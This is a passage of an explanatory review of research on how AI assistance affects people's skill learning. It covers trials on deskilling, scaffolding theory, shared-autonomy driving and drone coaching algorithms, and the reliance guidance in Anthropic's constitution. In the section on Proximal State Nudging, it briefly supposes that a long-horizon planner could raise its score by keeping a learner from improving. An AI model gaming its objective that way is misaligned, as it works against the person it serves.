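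Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for giving up. Normal effort may feel unusually slow after instant answers, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The first effect could wear off within minutes or get worse with years of daily use. We can't tell which from the trials, because everyone took the final test immediately.

### A new programming library

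In Shen and Tamkin's trial with the Trio library, the groups' quiz scores differed by 0.74 standard deviations. That is a large difference, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had 26 people. Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%, but the 4.15 points they give is about 15% of the quiz's 27 points.

In this trial the AI barely improved immediate results. The group with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, all 26 people with the assistant finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. People without it ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be why they did so much better on the debugging questions.

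Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens before they could run the main experiment.

### Changing the price of help

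The trials described so far did not penalize people for using help. Wu and colleagues deducted points for each hint and varied the deduction, which comes closer to testing what happens when help gets easier to use. People earned one point for solving a logic puzzle and lost 0.1 of a point per hint in one group and 0.18 in another. Each hint revealed the correct position of one object, without any explanation. A third group could not get hints.

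People were randomly assigned to groups, so differences between the groups are evidence of cause and effect. The cheap-hint group bought 6.7 hints on average, and the expensive-hint group bought 3.3. Between the first and last phases, which everyone did alone, the group without hints improved by 1.95 correct placements per minute, the expensive-hint group by 1.66 and the cheap-hint group by 1.32.

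This is the order that the feedback loop predicts, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference in hints bought, and the difference in improvement between the cheap-hint group and the group without hints, pass only a lenient statistical test, which checks for an effect in one direction and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm. Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups, but there was a clearer difference in speed. People who had had cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none. Since all three groups improved a great deal, cheap hints seem to have slowed learning rather than taken away existing skill.

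The study's other main finding is that people who spent more of the middle phase thinking before they bought a hint, or without buying one, improved more. One extra minute of independent thought out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of hints people bought was unrelated to their improvement once the analysis accounted for initial ability. This fits the idea that help does harm by replacing thought, but people chose how long to think, and those who thought longer may have been keener to learn in the first place.

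### Asking for explanations

Other trials have found no loss, or even a gain, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two of them. In the first, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave some of 117 participants ChatGPT while they wrote essays. Those participants wrote better essays, but the researchers found no difference in how much people learned or could apply elsewhere. In the second, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly the size of the losses in the Turkish school and the second fractions trial.

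*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* also reports a learning gain in mathematics. Among 274 participants, those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help.

What people ask for may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it generate text for them lost their gains once it was gone. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split when they watched recordings of how people had used the assistant:

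| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
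| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people who had no AI, who averaged 67% according to Anthropic. The seven also finished slightly sooner. The two people with the highest average had let the assistant write their code. They differed from the four at the top of the table mainly in asking about that code afterwards.

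Groups of two or four people prove very little, and all of these people chose how to use the assistant. People in Liu and colleagues' larger sample also chose how to use the AI. In their fractions trial with the pretest, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77% for the group that never had AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, which makes the comparison more convincing. But people who had access to the AI and said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Access without use is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, in ways that three easy pretest problems didn't detect. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

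The Turkish trial avoids this problem because the pupils did not choose their tutor. It suggests that a tutor that withholds answers does less damage than one that gives them. The trial found no learning benefit from such a tutor compared with no AI, while Contractor and Reyes found a benefit from an assistant that people could also use to write for them. The difference may come from the task, the assistant or the participants.

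### Whether the losses last

All the losses described above appeared within the same session as the help. They show that answers on demand can leave people worse at some tasks a few minutes later, but not that people stay worse. An hour's practice might be enough to catch up. Contractor and Reyes tested people again after a week and found that most of the gain remained. But Liu and colleagues cite one trial, by Barcaui (2025), that found lasting losses among undergraduates who had done their coursework with AI.

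Most of these trials also involved people learning or practising something in a classroom or an experiment, so they provide less evidence about deskilling among experienced workers. The best-known study of that is by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), who examined the risk that doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. It was an observational study at several medical centres, and Liu and colleagues count it among evidence that is largely correlational. This kind of study follows doctors at work, which a classroom trial cannot do, but without random assignment it is hard to rule out other causes of any loss of skill, such as changes in the doctors' patients or workload.

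People can also become dependent without losing any skill. Shen and Tamkin mention research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who did data science with AI. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants' new abilities disappeared without it.

Hardly any of this research tests whether good results lead people to delegate more, the step that makes Huang and Vishnoi's model a loop. In most of the trials, the researchers decided when help began and ended, so delegation had little time to grow. To test the model properly, researchers would have to let people choose how much to delegate over many weeks and regularly give them tasks to do alone. The model predicts that some people with nearly equal skill at the start, like Ana and Beth, would drift far apart. The closest evidence of this drift so far comes from four programmers in Shen and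 Tamkin's trial who began by asking the assistant a question or two and were having it write all their code by the second task.

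## How teachers withdraw support

Good teachers aim to eventually make their help unnecessary. Prieto and Dimitriadis (2026), in *An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing*, compare educational AI with psychotherapy and argue that learners should outgrow and abandon it as soon as possible. Teachers have a well-known method for withdrawing support, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. The method also relies on features of a classroom that are missing when someone uses an AI to get work done.

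### What a learner can almost do

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky objected to the idea that schools should wait for a child's abilities to mature before teaching the subjects that need them. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, Vygotsky (2017) complains that, on this view, teaching always trails behind development. He was more interested in abilities that are still forming. He defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the same child can solve "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers" (quoted in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*).

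For example, two trainee programmers might each find 50 of 100 bugs alone. With hints from a mentor, one finds 80 and the other finds 55. Although they do equally well alone, the first is much closer to finding harder bugs by herself.

The zone, like the assistance gap, is assisted performance minus unaided performance. But Vygotsky treats a large difference as a sign that someone is ready to learn, not that she is dependent. Which reading makes sense depends on the kind of help. If an AI fixes the bugs itself, both trainees may score 90, and you can't tell from their equal gaps of 40 which of them is ready for harder work. To find out what a learner can almost do, a teacher has to help without doing the task for her.

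### Scaffolding and the rule of contingent support

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, called this kind of help scaffolding. They studied a tutor who taught children aged three to five to build a pyramid of wooden blocks that they couldn't have built alone. University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things such a tutor does:

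- gets the child interested in the task
- simplifies it
- keeps the child working towards the goal
- points out where the child's work differs from the ideal
- limits frustration
- demonstrates how to do it

None of the six is withdrawing help, although builders do take scaffolding down when they finish. For that, David Wood and others developed the rule of contingent support, under which a tutor gives more help after failure and less after success. Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, a talk he gave to reading teachers in 2002, describes five levels of help:

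| Level | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a general comment, such as "I'm not sure about that" |
| 2 | Suggests something specific to do or look for |
| 3 | Makes a specific suggestion and also points to the right place |
| 4 | Offers a choice between two next steps |
| 5 | Demonstrates the next step |

*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) states the rule precisely enough to program. After a level 3 hint, a learner who succeeds gets her next hint at level 2, while a learner who asks for more help gets one at level 4.

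Suppose a mentor applies the rule in a debugging lesson. The trainee's first program is meant to add up a shop's sales for the week, but it leaves out the last day.

1. The trainee changes a line that has nothing to do with the error. The mentor tells her that the total still looks wrong (level 1).
2. She changes another unrelated line. The mentor suggests checking how many days the program adds up (level 2).
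3. She counts the days in the sales records, which are complete. The mentor points to the line that sets where the program stops, and asks her which day that is (level 3).
4. She sees that it stops a day early and corrects it. The mentor will start one level lower next time.
5. A second program leaves out the first day, and she gets stuck again. The mentor suggests checking where the count begins (level 2), and she fixes it.
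6. She gets stuck on a third program. The mentor says only that something isn't right yet (level 1), and she finds the error.
7. She fixes a fourth program by herself, and the mentor says nothing.

If she had failed at step 5, the mentor would have gone back up to level 3. This makes contingent fading different from a timetable, which would reduce the help after a set number of lessons whether or not she was coping.

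Wood finds the rule much harder to follow than it sounds. Tutors often repeat what they have just said in more detail, which makes it harder to understand. They also have to resist doing the next step themselves, which he thinks is one reason teachers of young children are so tired at the end of the day. The rule also doesn't cover every case. A trainee who ignores a suggestion may be trying something else that is just as useful. Wood would usually go along with her, unless she has to learn what the tutor suggested before she can learn what she is trying.

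### Diagnosis, fading and a test alone

A trainee fixes four similar programs while her mentor sits next to her. At the end of the lesson, he still doesn't know whether she can manage without him. To withdraw support properly, a teacher needs to find out what the learner can already do, follow a rule for gradually reducing help, and test the learner without help.

Wood and Wood's study had all three. They gave 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 an algebra test, then two sessions with a computer tutor that followed the contingent rule. The pupils also took short pencil-and-paper tests before and after each session, and again about four weeks later.

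In the tutor's records, a pupil's speed, errors and requests for help together accounted for 63% of the variation in scores on the first algebra test. The number of problems pupils solved did not help predict scores, because with enough help almost everyone eventually solved everything. An AI that judged its user by the work they finished together would have the same problem. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, say that an AI needs to distinguish finishing a task from lasting mastery before it can safely withdraw support, and that human teachers find this difficult too.

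The test also has to cover the work the learner will do later. Vygotsky describes experiments by Woodworth and Thorndike in which adults practised judging short lines but still could not judge long ones. Similarly, our trainee may be able to find a missing day but not a security hole. Wood and Wood's tutor therefore moved on to related problems that pupils had not practised, so that the researchers could see how much help the pupils needed with them.

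The rule covers how much help to give, but not when to give it. Wood once thought the timing was fairly simple, but he came to believe that nobody can say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle. So in the computer tutor, he and Heather Wood let pupils decide when to ask for help. John Anderson, a pioneer of computer tutoring, warned him that pupils might use help to avoid effort. Wood was more worried about those who needed help and didn't ask for it. He describes some who made as many as 30 wrong attempts in a row. Among the pupils who started out knowing less, those who asked for help more tended to learn more, though this doesn't prove that asking was the cause.

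Anderson's worry fits the Turkish school trial better, because the most common message to GPT Base there was a request for the answer. The Woods' pupils had to work through the levels to get a demonstration, while pupils with GPT Base could just ask for a solution. An assistant may need to encourage some people to accept a hint and make others wait for the answer.

### Whether fading improves learning

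The classic evidence for contingent support is Wood, Wood and Middleton's *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (1978). The researchers taught young children to build the pyramid in one of four ways: by demonstration, by talking, by switching between the two, or by the contingent rule. The children then tried to build it alone. The contingent group did far better, but each group had only eight children. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the education writer Carl Hendrick reports effects of 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations and rightly calls effects of that size implausible. By comparison, the loss from GPT Base in the Turkish trial was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

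*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, using the same task and the same four kinds of instruction. The researchers published their plan in advance. Tutors followed their instructions about as accurately as in 1978. This time, children who had received contingent help did no better alone than the others.

According to Hendrick, the other three groups performed much as they had in 1978, but the eight children in the original contingent group had made far more attempts than the children in the new study. Those eight may have been unusually keen.

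This is strong evidence against the claim that the contingent rule greatly improves learning, at least for three-year-olds with this puzzle. It doesn't show that help was useless, because every group received some instruction. It also doesn't test fading separately, because the rule also adds help after failure. Smit told Hendrick that many of the children had trouble paying attention, which might matter less with adults. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, she says that scaffolding can still work but is more complicated than a simple set of steps.

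Research with older learners also provides less evidence for fading than one might expect. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland et al., 2017) combined 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Computer-based scaffolding improved results by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but the benefit was about the same whether or not the amount of support changed over time. This comparison is between experiments that also differed in other ways, so it can't rule out a benefit from fading. But it suggests that good support can teach people something even if nobody withdraws it gradually.

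Experiments on physical skills give a better reason to withdraw help. In *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning*, Winstein and Schmidt (1990) had people practise moving a lever in a set pattern. One group received feedback after every attempt, and the other after about half of their attempts, and less often as practice went on. The two groups did about equally well during practice, but the second did better the next day, when neither group received feedback. According to the "guidance hypothesis", constant feedback steers people so well that they don't learn to notice their own errors. Researchers disagree about how far this extends to more complex skills.

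Too little help can also slow learning. Koedinger and Aleven (2007), in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*, call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Giving an answer saves time and prevents pointless struggle, but withholding it makes the learner do the thinking. Some made-up figures show why the best choice can change. In an hour, a beginner could:

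- read 20 worked solutions and learn 0.5 units from each, or 10 in total
- solve 10 problems with hints and learn 2 units from each, or 20 in total
- try 5 problems alone, solve 2 of them and learn 3 units from each success, or 6 in total

She should start with hints. Once she can solve 9 problems an hour alone, she will learn 27 units working alone and less with hints. The case for fading depends on this kind of change, but a teacher or an AI has to guess the figures for each learner. A bad guess could do more harm than fading does good, which may be partly why the benefits of fading are hard to find.

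### Where an AI differs from a teacher

Pupils usually accept that they are in school to learn, but someone using an AI assistant often just wants the result. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, nevertheless argue that the principle "scaffold, do not substitute" should apply to any AI system that affects how people think. They studied essays by 49 students at three Swiss schools, and 26 of the essays described at least one way for an AI to support thinking instead of replacing it. Some students wanted an AI that would ask them questions or hold back the answer. But the students were writing about whether AI changes what it means to learn, so their essays are poor evidence of what people want from an AI when they have a deadline at work.

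Designers can deal with much of this difference by asking people which skills they want to build or keep. A programmer might ask for hints when she debugs and finished answers when she fills in her tax return. She could also tell the assistant in advance to offer two hints before any fix, in case she is tempted to ask for the answer when tired.

Teachers can also choose exercises that suit the learner. Wood thinks learners need to succeed often, because someone who is unsure about too many things at once can't tell what the feedback refers to. Tasks at work don't arrive in an order that suits the learner, and an employer may not accept a late or wrong result so that someone can learn. An assistant could separate practice from work. For example, it could fix a programmer's urgent bug immediately and offer her a similar one to try without help on a quieter day. This works only if she or her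 employer is willing to set aside time for practice.

An AI can do some things that no person can be taught to do. A lawyer can't learn to read a million documents in an hour, however much she practices. She can learn to decide what to look for and to check a sample of the results, so an assistant could hand those parts of the task over to her. She will still depend on a machine, or on many other people, to do the reading.

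The end of a course, when a school sets a date for the exam, takes away the textbooks and watches the pupils, is harder to reproduce. A single AI developer can schedule a test, but it can't stop someone from using another company's assistant. Prieto and Dimitriadis point out that the designers of educational software don't control what other tools students have. Shen and Tamkin struggled to stop people from using AI even in an experiment. Designers could solve this problem if an employer or a school supervised the test, but not by changing the assistant alone.

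A teacher also has other pupils, which gives her a reason to leave a capable learner alone, while software can stay available to everyone. A child who has learned to tie her shoelaces rarely goes back to her parents for help, because waiting for them takes longer, but a programmer who has learned to debug alone may go back to an assistant that is still faster, and lose the skill again. Fading could make her independent, but she would need regular practice to stay that way.

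Woollaston and colleagues suggest focusing less on when an AI should withdraw and more on whether students can regulate their own use of it. A programmer who regulated her use well would notice when she was losing a skill she cared about and put the assistant aside for a while. This aim is more modest than handover, since she might keep using the assistant for the rest of her career. It may also be more realistic for tasks that the AI will always do faster.

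## Assistance algorithms that train unaided skill

Researchers have built assistants that train people to drive, park or fly by themselves, by comparing how people perform with and without help. In a driving simulator, for example, a program can measure this difference by having people drive the same bend both ways, whereas a mentor usually has to guess how a trainee would do alone. This work shows that, for some narrow tasks, developers can write the aim of improving unaided performance as a formula and design a machine to optimize for it. It is less clear how much people learn from these machines.

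### How blending hides mistakes

Most of these assistants build on shared autonomy, in which a machine combines a person's input with its own. The usual method is linear blending, a weighted average of the two inputs. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes it as the de facto standard in shared control, with wide use in assistive wheelchairs. In simple notation:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{expert}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}}$$

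Here $u$ is the command the vehicle carries out, and $\alpha$ is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine does).

Suppose a learner turns the wheel 20 degrees at a bend that needs 50. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the car steers at 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 degrees. The assistance reduces her error from 30 degrees to 6. She gets round the bend with no sign that she would have gone off the track without help.

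For someone in a wheelchair whose hands shake, this may be the right kind of help for life. Designers have mostly had such users in mind, so they choose $\alpha$ to suit the task rather than to teach. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the robot's share rises with its confidence about what the person is trying to do, but only up to 0.8, so that the person always keeps some control. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a balance between too little help, which leaves the user with a lot of work, and too much, which can erode her sense of control.

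A learner also can't tell what she did from what the machine did. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025), novices drove a simulated racing car with $\alpha$ at 0.8. One said afterwards, "it was hard for me to know how to improve my driving skills".

### Proximal State Nudging

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang et al., 2026) presents an algorithm designed to let people learn while keeping the safety of shared autonomy. It steers learners towards situations they seem ready to learn from and gives less help there. The name refers to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development.

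The algorithm works with states. A state describes the learner's situation at one moment, such as the car's position, angle and speed. The task also has a reward, which is higher for better driving. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the learnability of each state, $L(s)$, as the expected reward from that state with help minus the expected reward without it. It rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
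2. It lowers its share of control where learnability is high, using $\alpha' = \alpha\,(1 - L(s))$.
3. It samples several short trajectories that the car could follow, scores each one, and takes the first action of the best. Then it plans again from the new state.
4. After more practice, it collects new episodes with and without help and estimates learnability again, because a bend that was too hard at first may now be easy.

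The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

$$J = w_1 \times \text{average learnability} + w_2 \times \text{task reward}$$

Suppose a learner is approaching a tight bend, both weights are 0.5, and the program has two lines to compare:

| Line through the bend | Average learnability | Task reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wide | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The program nudges her towards the wide line. If that line were likely to end in the barrier, its task reward might be only 0.2 and its score 0.45, so the program would choose the tidy line. When she reaches a state on the wide line with a learnability of 0.7, the machine's share falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The same 30-degree steering mistake now leaves the car about 23 degrees out instead of 6, so she is far more likely to notice it.

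Learnability is the assistance gap measured from a particular state, so the system seeks out the states where its help makes the most difference. This can reduce dependence only because the system then withholds part of that help. As with Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap shows where practice is likely to be useful.

Srivastava and colleagues expect the gap to be small when the task is too easy or too hard, since help would change little in either case. For tasks that are too hard, this depends on how strong the help is. A machine that can drive a complete beginner round any bend will make the most difference on the bends she is least able to drive herself, and she may learn nothing from them.

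In the 2025 racing study, Srivastava and colleagues paid a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 novices and rank whether each should work first on steering, braking or throttle. For the ten who had driven with strong help, rankings based on the gap agreed with the coach's more than 90% of the time. Rankings that ignored how people drove with help did significantly worse. The test was small and had only three skills to rank, but it suggests that the gap contains information a good teacher would use.

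The score rewards time spent in states with a large gap, and the gap shrinks as the learner improves. A planner that maximized the same score over months could therefore raise it by keeping her from improving. The program can't do this because it looks only a few steps ahead.

### A simulated lander and two driving studies

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the algorithm on LunarLander, a simple game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. The students were neural networks that learned by trial and error over 300 attempts. The algorithm updated its estimates of learnability every 30 attempts. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.1 because more help did not improve the students' performance with assistance and made them perform worse without it.

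Across ten runs, students trained with Proximal State Nudging did better alone than students trained with three other kinds of assistance or with none, and they crashed less while learning. But these students were neural networks, which had an advantage over human drivers. The algorithm adds the action that the assistant actually took to the student's experience, so a network can learn directly from the correction, while a human driver feels only the blend of their own action and the assistant's.

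The researchers then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, to drive in a simulator. Thirty raced and thirty parallel parked. In each task, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blending at $\alpha = 0.8$, and ten without assistance. The racers drove two laps without help, two practice laps, and two more without help. Each lap had a three-minute limit, so no racer practised for more than about six minutes. The parking group practised four times between the unaided tests, and their final tests included a starting angle they hadn't seen before.

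The paper's summary reports gains in unaided skill "up to 7x" those from blending, and 50% fewer collisions than self-practice. The detailed results are more mixed:

| Proximal State Nudging compared with | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Blending, unaided improvement | About 5 times as large for lap time | More than 7 times as large, from the unfamiliar angle |
| Self-practice, unaided improvement | Smoother and closer to an expert's driving, but a smaller gain in lap time | Larger, though clear mainly from the unfamiliar angle |
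| Self-practice, collisions during practice | Less than 50% as many | Less than 60% as many |
| Blending, collisions during practice | Similarly few | Significantly more |

The figure of 7 is a ratio between two improvements, and ratios like this are unstable when one group hardly improves. For example, if Proximal State Nudging cut parking times by 3.5 seconds and blending cut them by half a second, the ratio would be 7, but if blending cut them by one second, it would be 3.5. The paper gives the underlying averages only in bar charts with standard errors. Each group had ten people, so one or two unusual drivers could change an average considerably.

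Self-practice improved lap times significantly more than Proximal State Nudging did. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people practising alone may have fixated on lap time and neglected smooth control. That may be right, but participants were told to finish each lap as quickly as possible. The claim that the algorithm "resolved" the trade-off between help and learning therefore seems too strong. People learned more with it than with blending, and crashed less than they did alone. Someone who only wanted faster laps in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, would have done better to practise alone, but in a real car, avoiding half the crashes might well be worth a slower lap.

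The driving studies also left out parts of the algorithm. The researchers estimated learnability in advance from other novices and kept it fixed for the hour, so the studies didn't test whether the system can adjust as a person improves. In the parking study, they set the task reward to a constant, so only learnability affected which starting point the system chose.

In the 2025 study, which used the same racetrack, Srivastava and colleagues gave 30 people five minutes of practice, either alone or with a system called Z-COACH. Z-COACH used the assistance gap to pick one control, such as the throttle, for the learner to operate unaided, and supplied 80% of the input to the other two. Average lap time fell by 29 seconds with Z-COACH (interval 19.5 to 38.7) and by 11 seconds with self-practice (interval from 23.8 seconds faster to 2.6 seconds slower).

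A coach beat self-practice on lap time in 2025 but did worse than it in 2026. This may be because Z-COACH didn't blend its input with people's own on the control they were practising, so they could tell that any mistakes they made with it were theirs. The groups were small, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

### Bumpers and drills

*Fake It till You Make It* (Bragg and Brunskill, 2019) was an earlier attempt to combine help with learning, a goal it called "learning-compatible performance support". It proposed an algorithm named Stochastic Q Bumpers, which compares the long-term reward expected from the student's action with that expected from the best action. The algorithm may override the student only if the difference passes a threshold, and it becomes more likely to do so as the difference grows.

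Suppose the best action in a flight simulator has an expected score of 100 and the threshold is 20. If the student's choice would lead to 90, the assistant lets her make the mistake. If it would lead to 40, the assistant will probably step in. Under blending, the assistant reduces both mistakes by the same proportion.

The bumpers let a student learn from small errors in whatever situation she is in, but they don't guide her to the situations where she has most to learn. They also require good estimates of what every action is worth, which are hard to get outside simple simulations. Bragg and Brunskill tested the method on simulated users. Srivastava and colleagues found that simulated students learned more in LunarLander with Proximal State Nudging than with the bumpers, but they left the bumpers out of the driving studies because the expert that the method requires was too hard to train.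 How the two methods compare for human learners is therefore still unknown.

Another approach is to set exercises for the student instead of sharing control. Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*. It uses a program called CompILE to cut recordings of an expert into short segments and group similar ones as skills, which nobody has to name in advance. The system then picks a few test tasks that together cover as many skills as possible and observes the student attempting them.

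If the expert used a skill in a task and the student didn't, the system counts it against her, more heavily if the skill comes early. For example, if her attempt falls 12 points short of perfect, the system counts 12 points against her for missing the first skill but only 4 for missing the third, because she may never have got far enough to need it. The system then builds drills from sequences in which experts often use her weak skills. A student who struggles with the letter "p" in "person" might practise writing "puppet".

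The researchers tested this on parking a simulated car with a joystick and on writing Balinese characters with a mouse. People who practised the discovered skills improved about 40% more than people who practised whole tasks, a statistically significant difference. Individual drills seemed to add as much as 25% more, but that evidence is weaker, with p-values of about 0.06 for writing and 0.09 for parking. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drills had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

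People did not always rate the most effective exercises as the most helpful. In the parking task, people given individual drills improved more on average than those who practised separate skills, but rated their practice as less helpful. They were also about twice as likely to try reversing into a space, as the expert did. An assistant that chose exercises by users' ratings would have dropped these drills.

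### Rewarding a coach for unaided performance

Proximal State Nudging uses unaided performance to find good places to practise. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, make it the goal itself. Their coach teaches people to fly a simulated racing drone through gates. Its ideal reward, the "Value of Independence", is what the learner could expect to achieve if the coach stopped helping immediately:

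$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid \text{no more help}\right]$$

Each $r$ is the reward at one future step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose each gate takes one step and earns 1 point, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A pilot who would pass three gates alone before crashing has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A pilot who would pass only one has a value of 1, even if the coach is currently helping her pass all twelve.

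The learner and the coach don't share a reward, so this is not an assistance game. The learner's reward depends on how well she flies with help, so she would take more help than the coach wants to give. Wang and colleagues argue that coaching needs this conflict. The participants had agreed to be coached, which removes most of the worry about paternalism, but the formula would work the same way on someone who hadn't agreed.

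The ideal reward takes a lot of computation because it requires working out what would happen if the coach left at each moment. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the coach on simulated learners whose skill could be read directly, and rewarded it whenever that skill rose. They prove that if one coach makes learners at least as likely to improve as another does at every skill level, it will also do at least as well on average unaided performance. The proof assumes that more skilled learners do better alone and that skill never falls, so it doesn't cover skill loss, which is a large part of what such a coach is supposed to prevent.

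In the study, 33 people, mostly complete beginners, flew 15 practice laps over about 40 minutes. They controlled only the steering. They then flew two laps alone, which the researchers compared with two they had flown at the start:

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to raise unaided skill | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Fades help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
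| Intervenes as little as safety allows | 6.2% | 1.11 |

The new coach ranked first on both measures, and its learners clearly improved. But the differences between the coaches had p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, so chance could plausibly explain them. The study also had no group that practised without an AI. That comparison would be the most useful one to add, because people who practised alone gained the most speed in the 2026 racing study.

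### What coding would require

Srivastava and colleagues suggest their method could extend to programming, where an assistant can supply a fragment, a line or a whole function. If learnability were high, the assistant might write one line of a fix and leave the rest to the programmer. However, driving simulators have several features that ordinary work lacks.

Performance is easier to score in racing, where everyone agrees that a lower lap time is better, than in programming, where code can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole or be impossible for the next person to understand. If the reward leaves out security and readability, the assistant will misjudge where the user is learning and may teach bad habits.

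Skill is also much easier to measure on a racetrack than in programming. Different novices can drive the same bend with and without help, and the same novice can drive it again a minute later. But after the AI has shown a programmer how to fix a bug, she can't try it again as though she had never seen it, so the assistant has to estimate her unaided skill from other bugs that may be easier or harder.

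All the systems described here rely on some kind of expert. For racing, Srivastava and colleagues could start with a few laps by a member of a local racing club. AI can already serve as the expert in much of programming. But when someone asks an AI whether to leave her job, no expert has an answer that the AI could safely blend with hers.

The participants had also come to learn, whereas someone driving to hospital would not want her car to take a bend wide to teach her something.

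Every human test took place in the same session as the practice. The benefit of withholding help may appear only later, as it did in Winstein and Schmidt's lever experiment, so these tests may underestimate what people gain. They may also overestimate it, if people soon forget what they learned. Longer studies could settle this fairly easily. It would be much harder to write down a reward for good judgement, or to find an expert policy for it.

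## What current language models are told to do about dependence

Chatbots get many kinds of requests, so their developers have no measure like a lap time to show how well a user would do alone. Anthropic and OpenAI instead describe in plain language how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow those descriptions. Both companies let people rely on AI for many things.

### Which kinds of reliance the companies accept

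Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to encourage people to use or rely on it excessively when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is bad for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

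Anthropic adds a second test for information and advice. It thinks people can healthily rely on an AI whose answers they can't check, as they do with a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided they would trust the AI less if it became unreliable.

The first test resembles Russell's view that a machine should find its aim in people's own preferences, and it has the same weakness. The programmer who could once find 75 of 100 bugs alone and now finds 50 might not endorse her reliance if she knew about the drop. But she may not notice it, just as the pupils in the Turkish school trial did not notice that they had learned less. Claude sees only her request for a fix, so it has little reason to think she would object unless someone tests her without AI and tells Claude the result. The test also can't help the 1,000 power engineers, each of whom could reflect carefully and still endorse skipping the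 training.

Anthropic is at least as worried about Claude holding back too much as about people depending on it. It calls moralizing and paternalism disrespectful, and says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it that way. Companies that build products on Claude can also restrict its default behavior, so a school could presumably have it give only hints.

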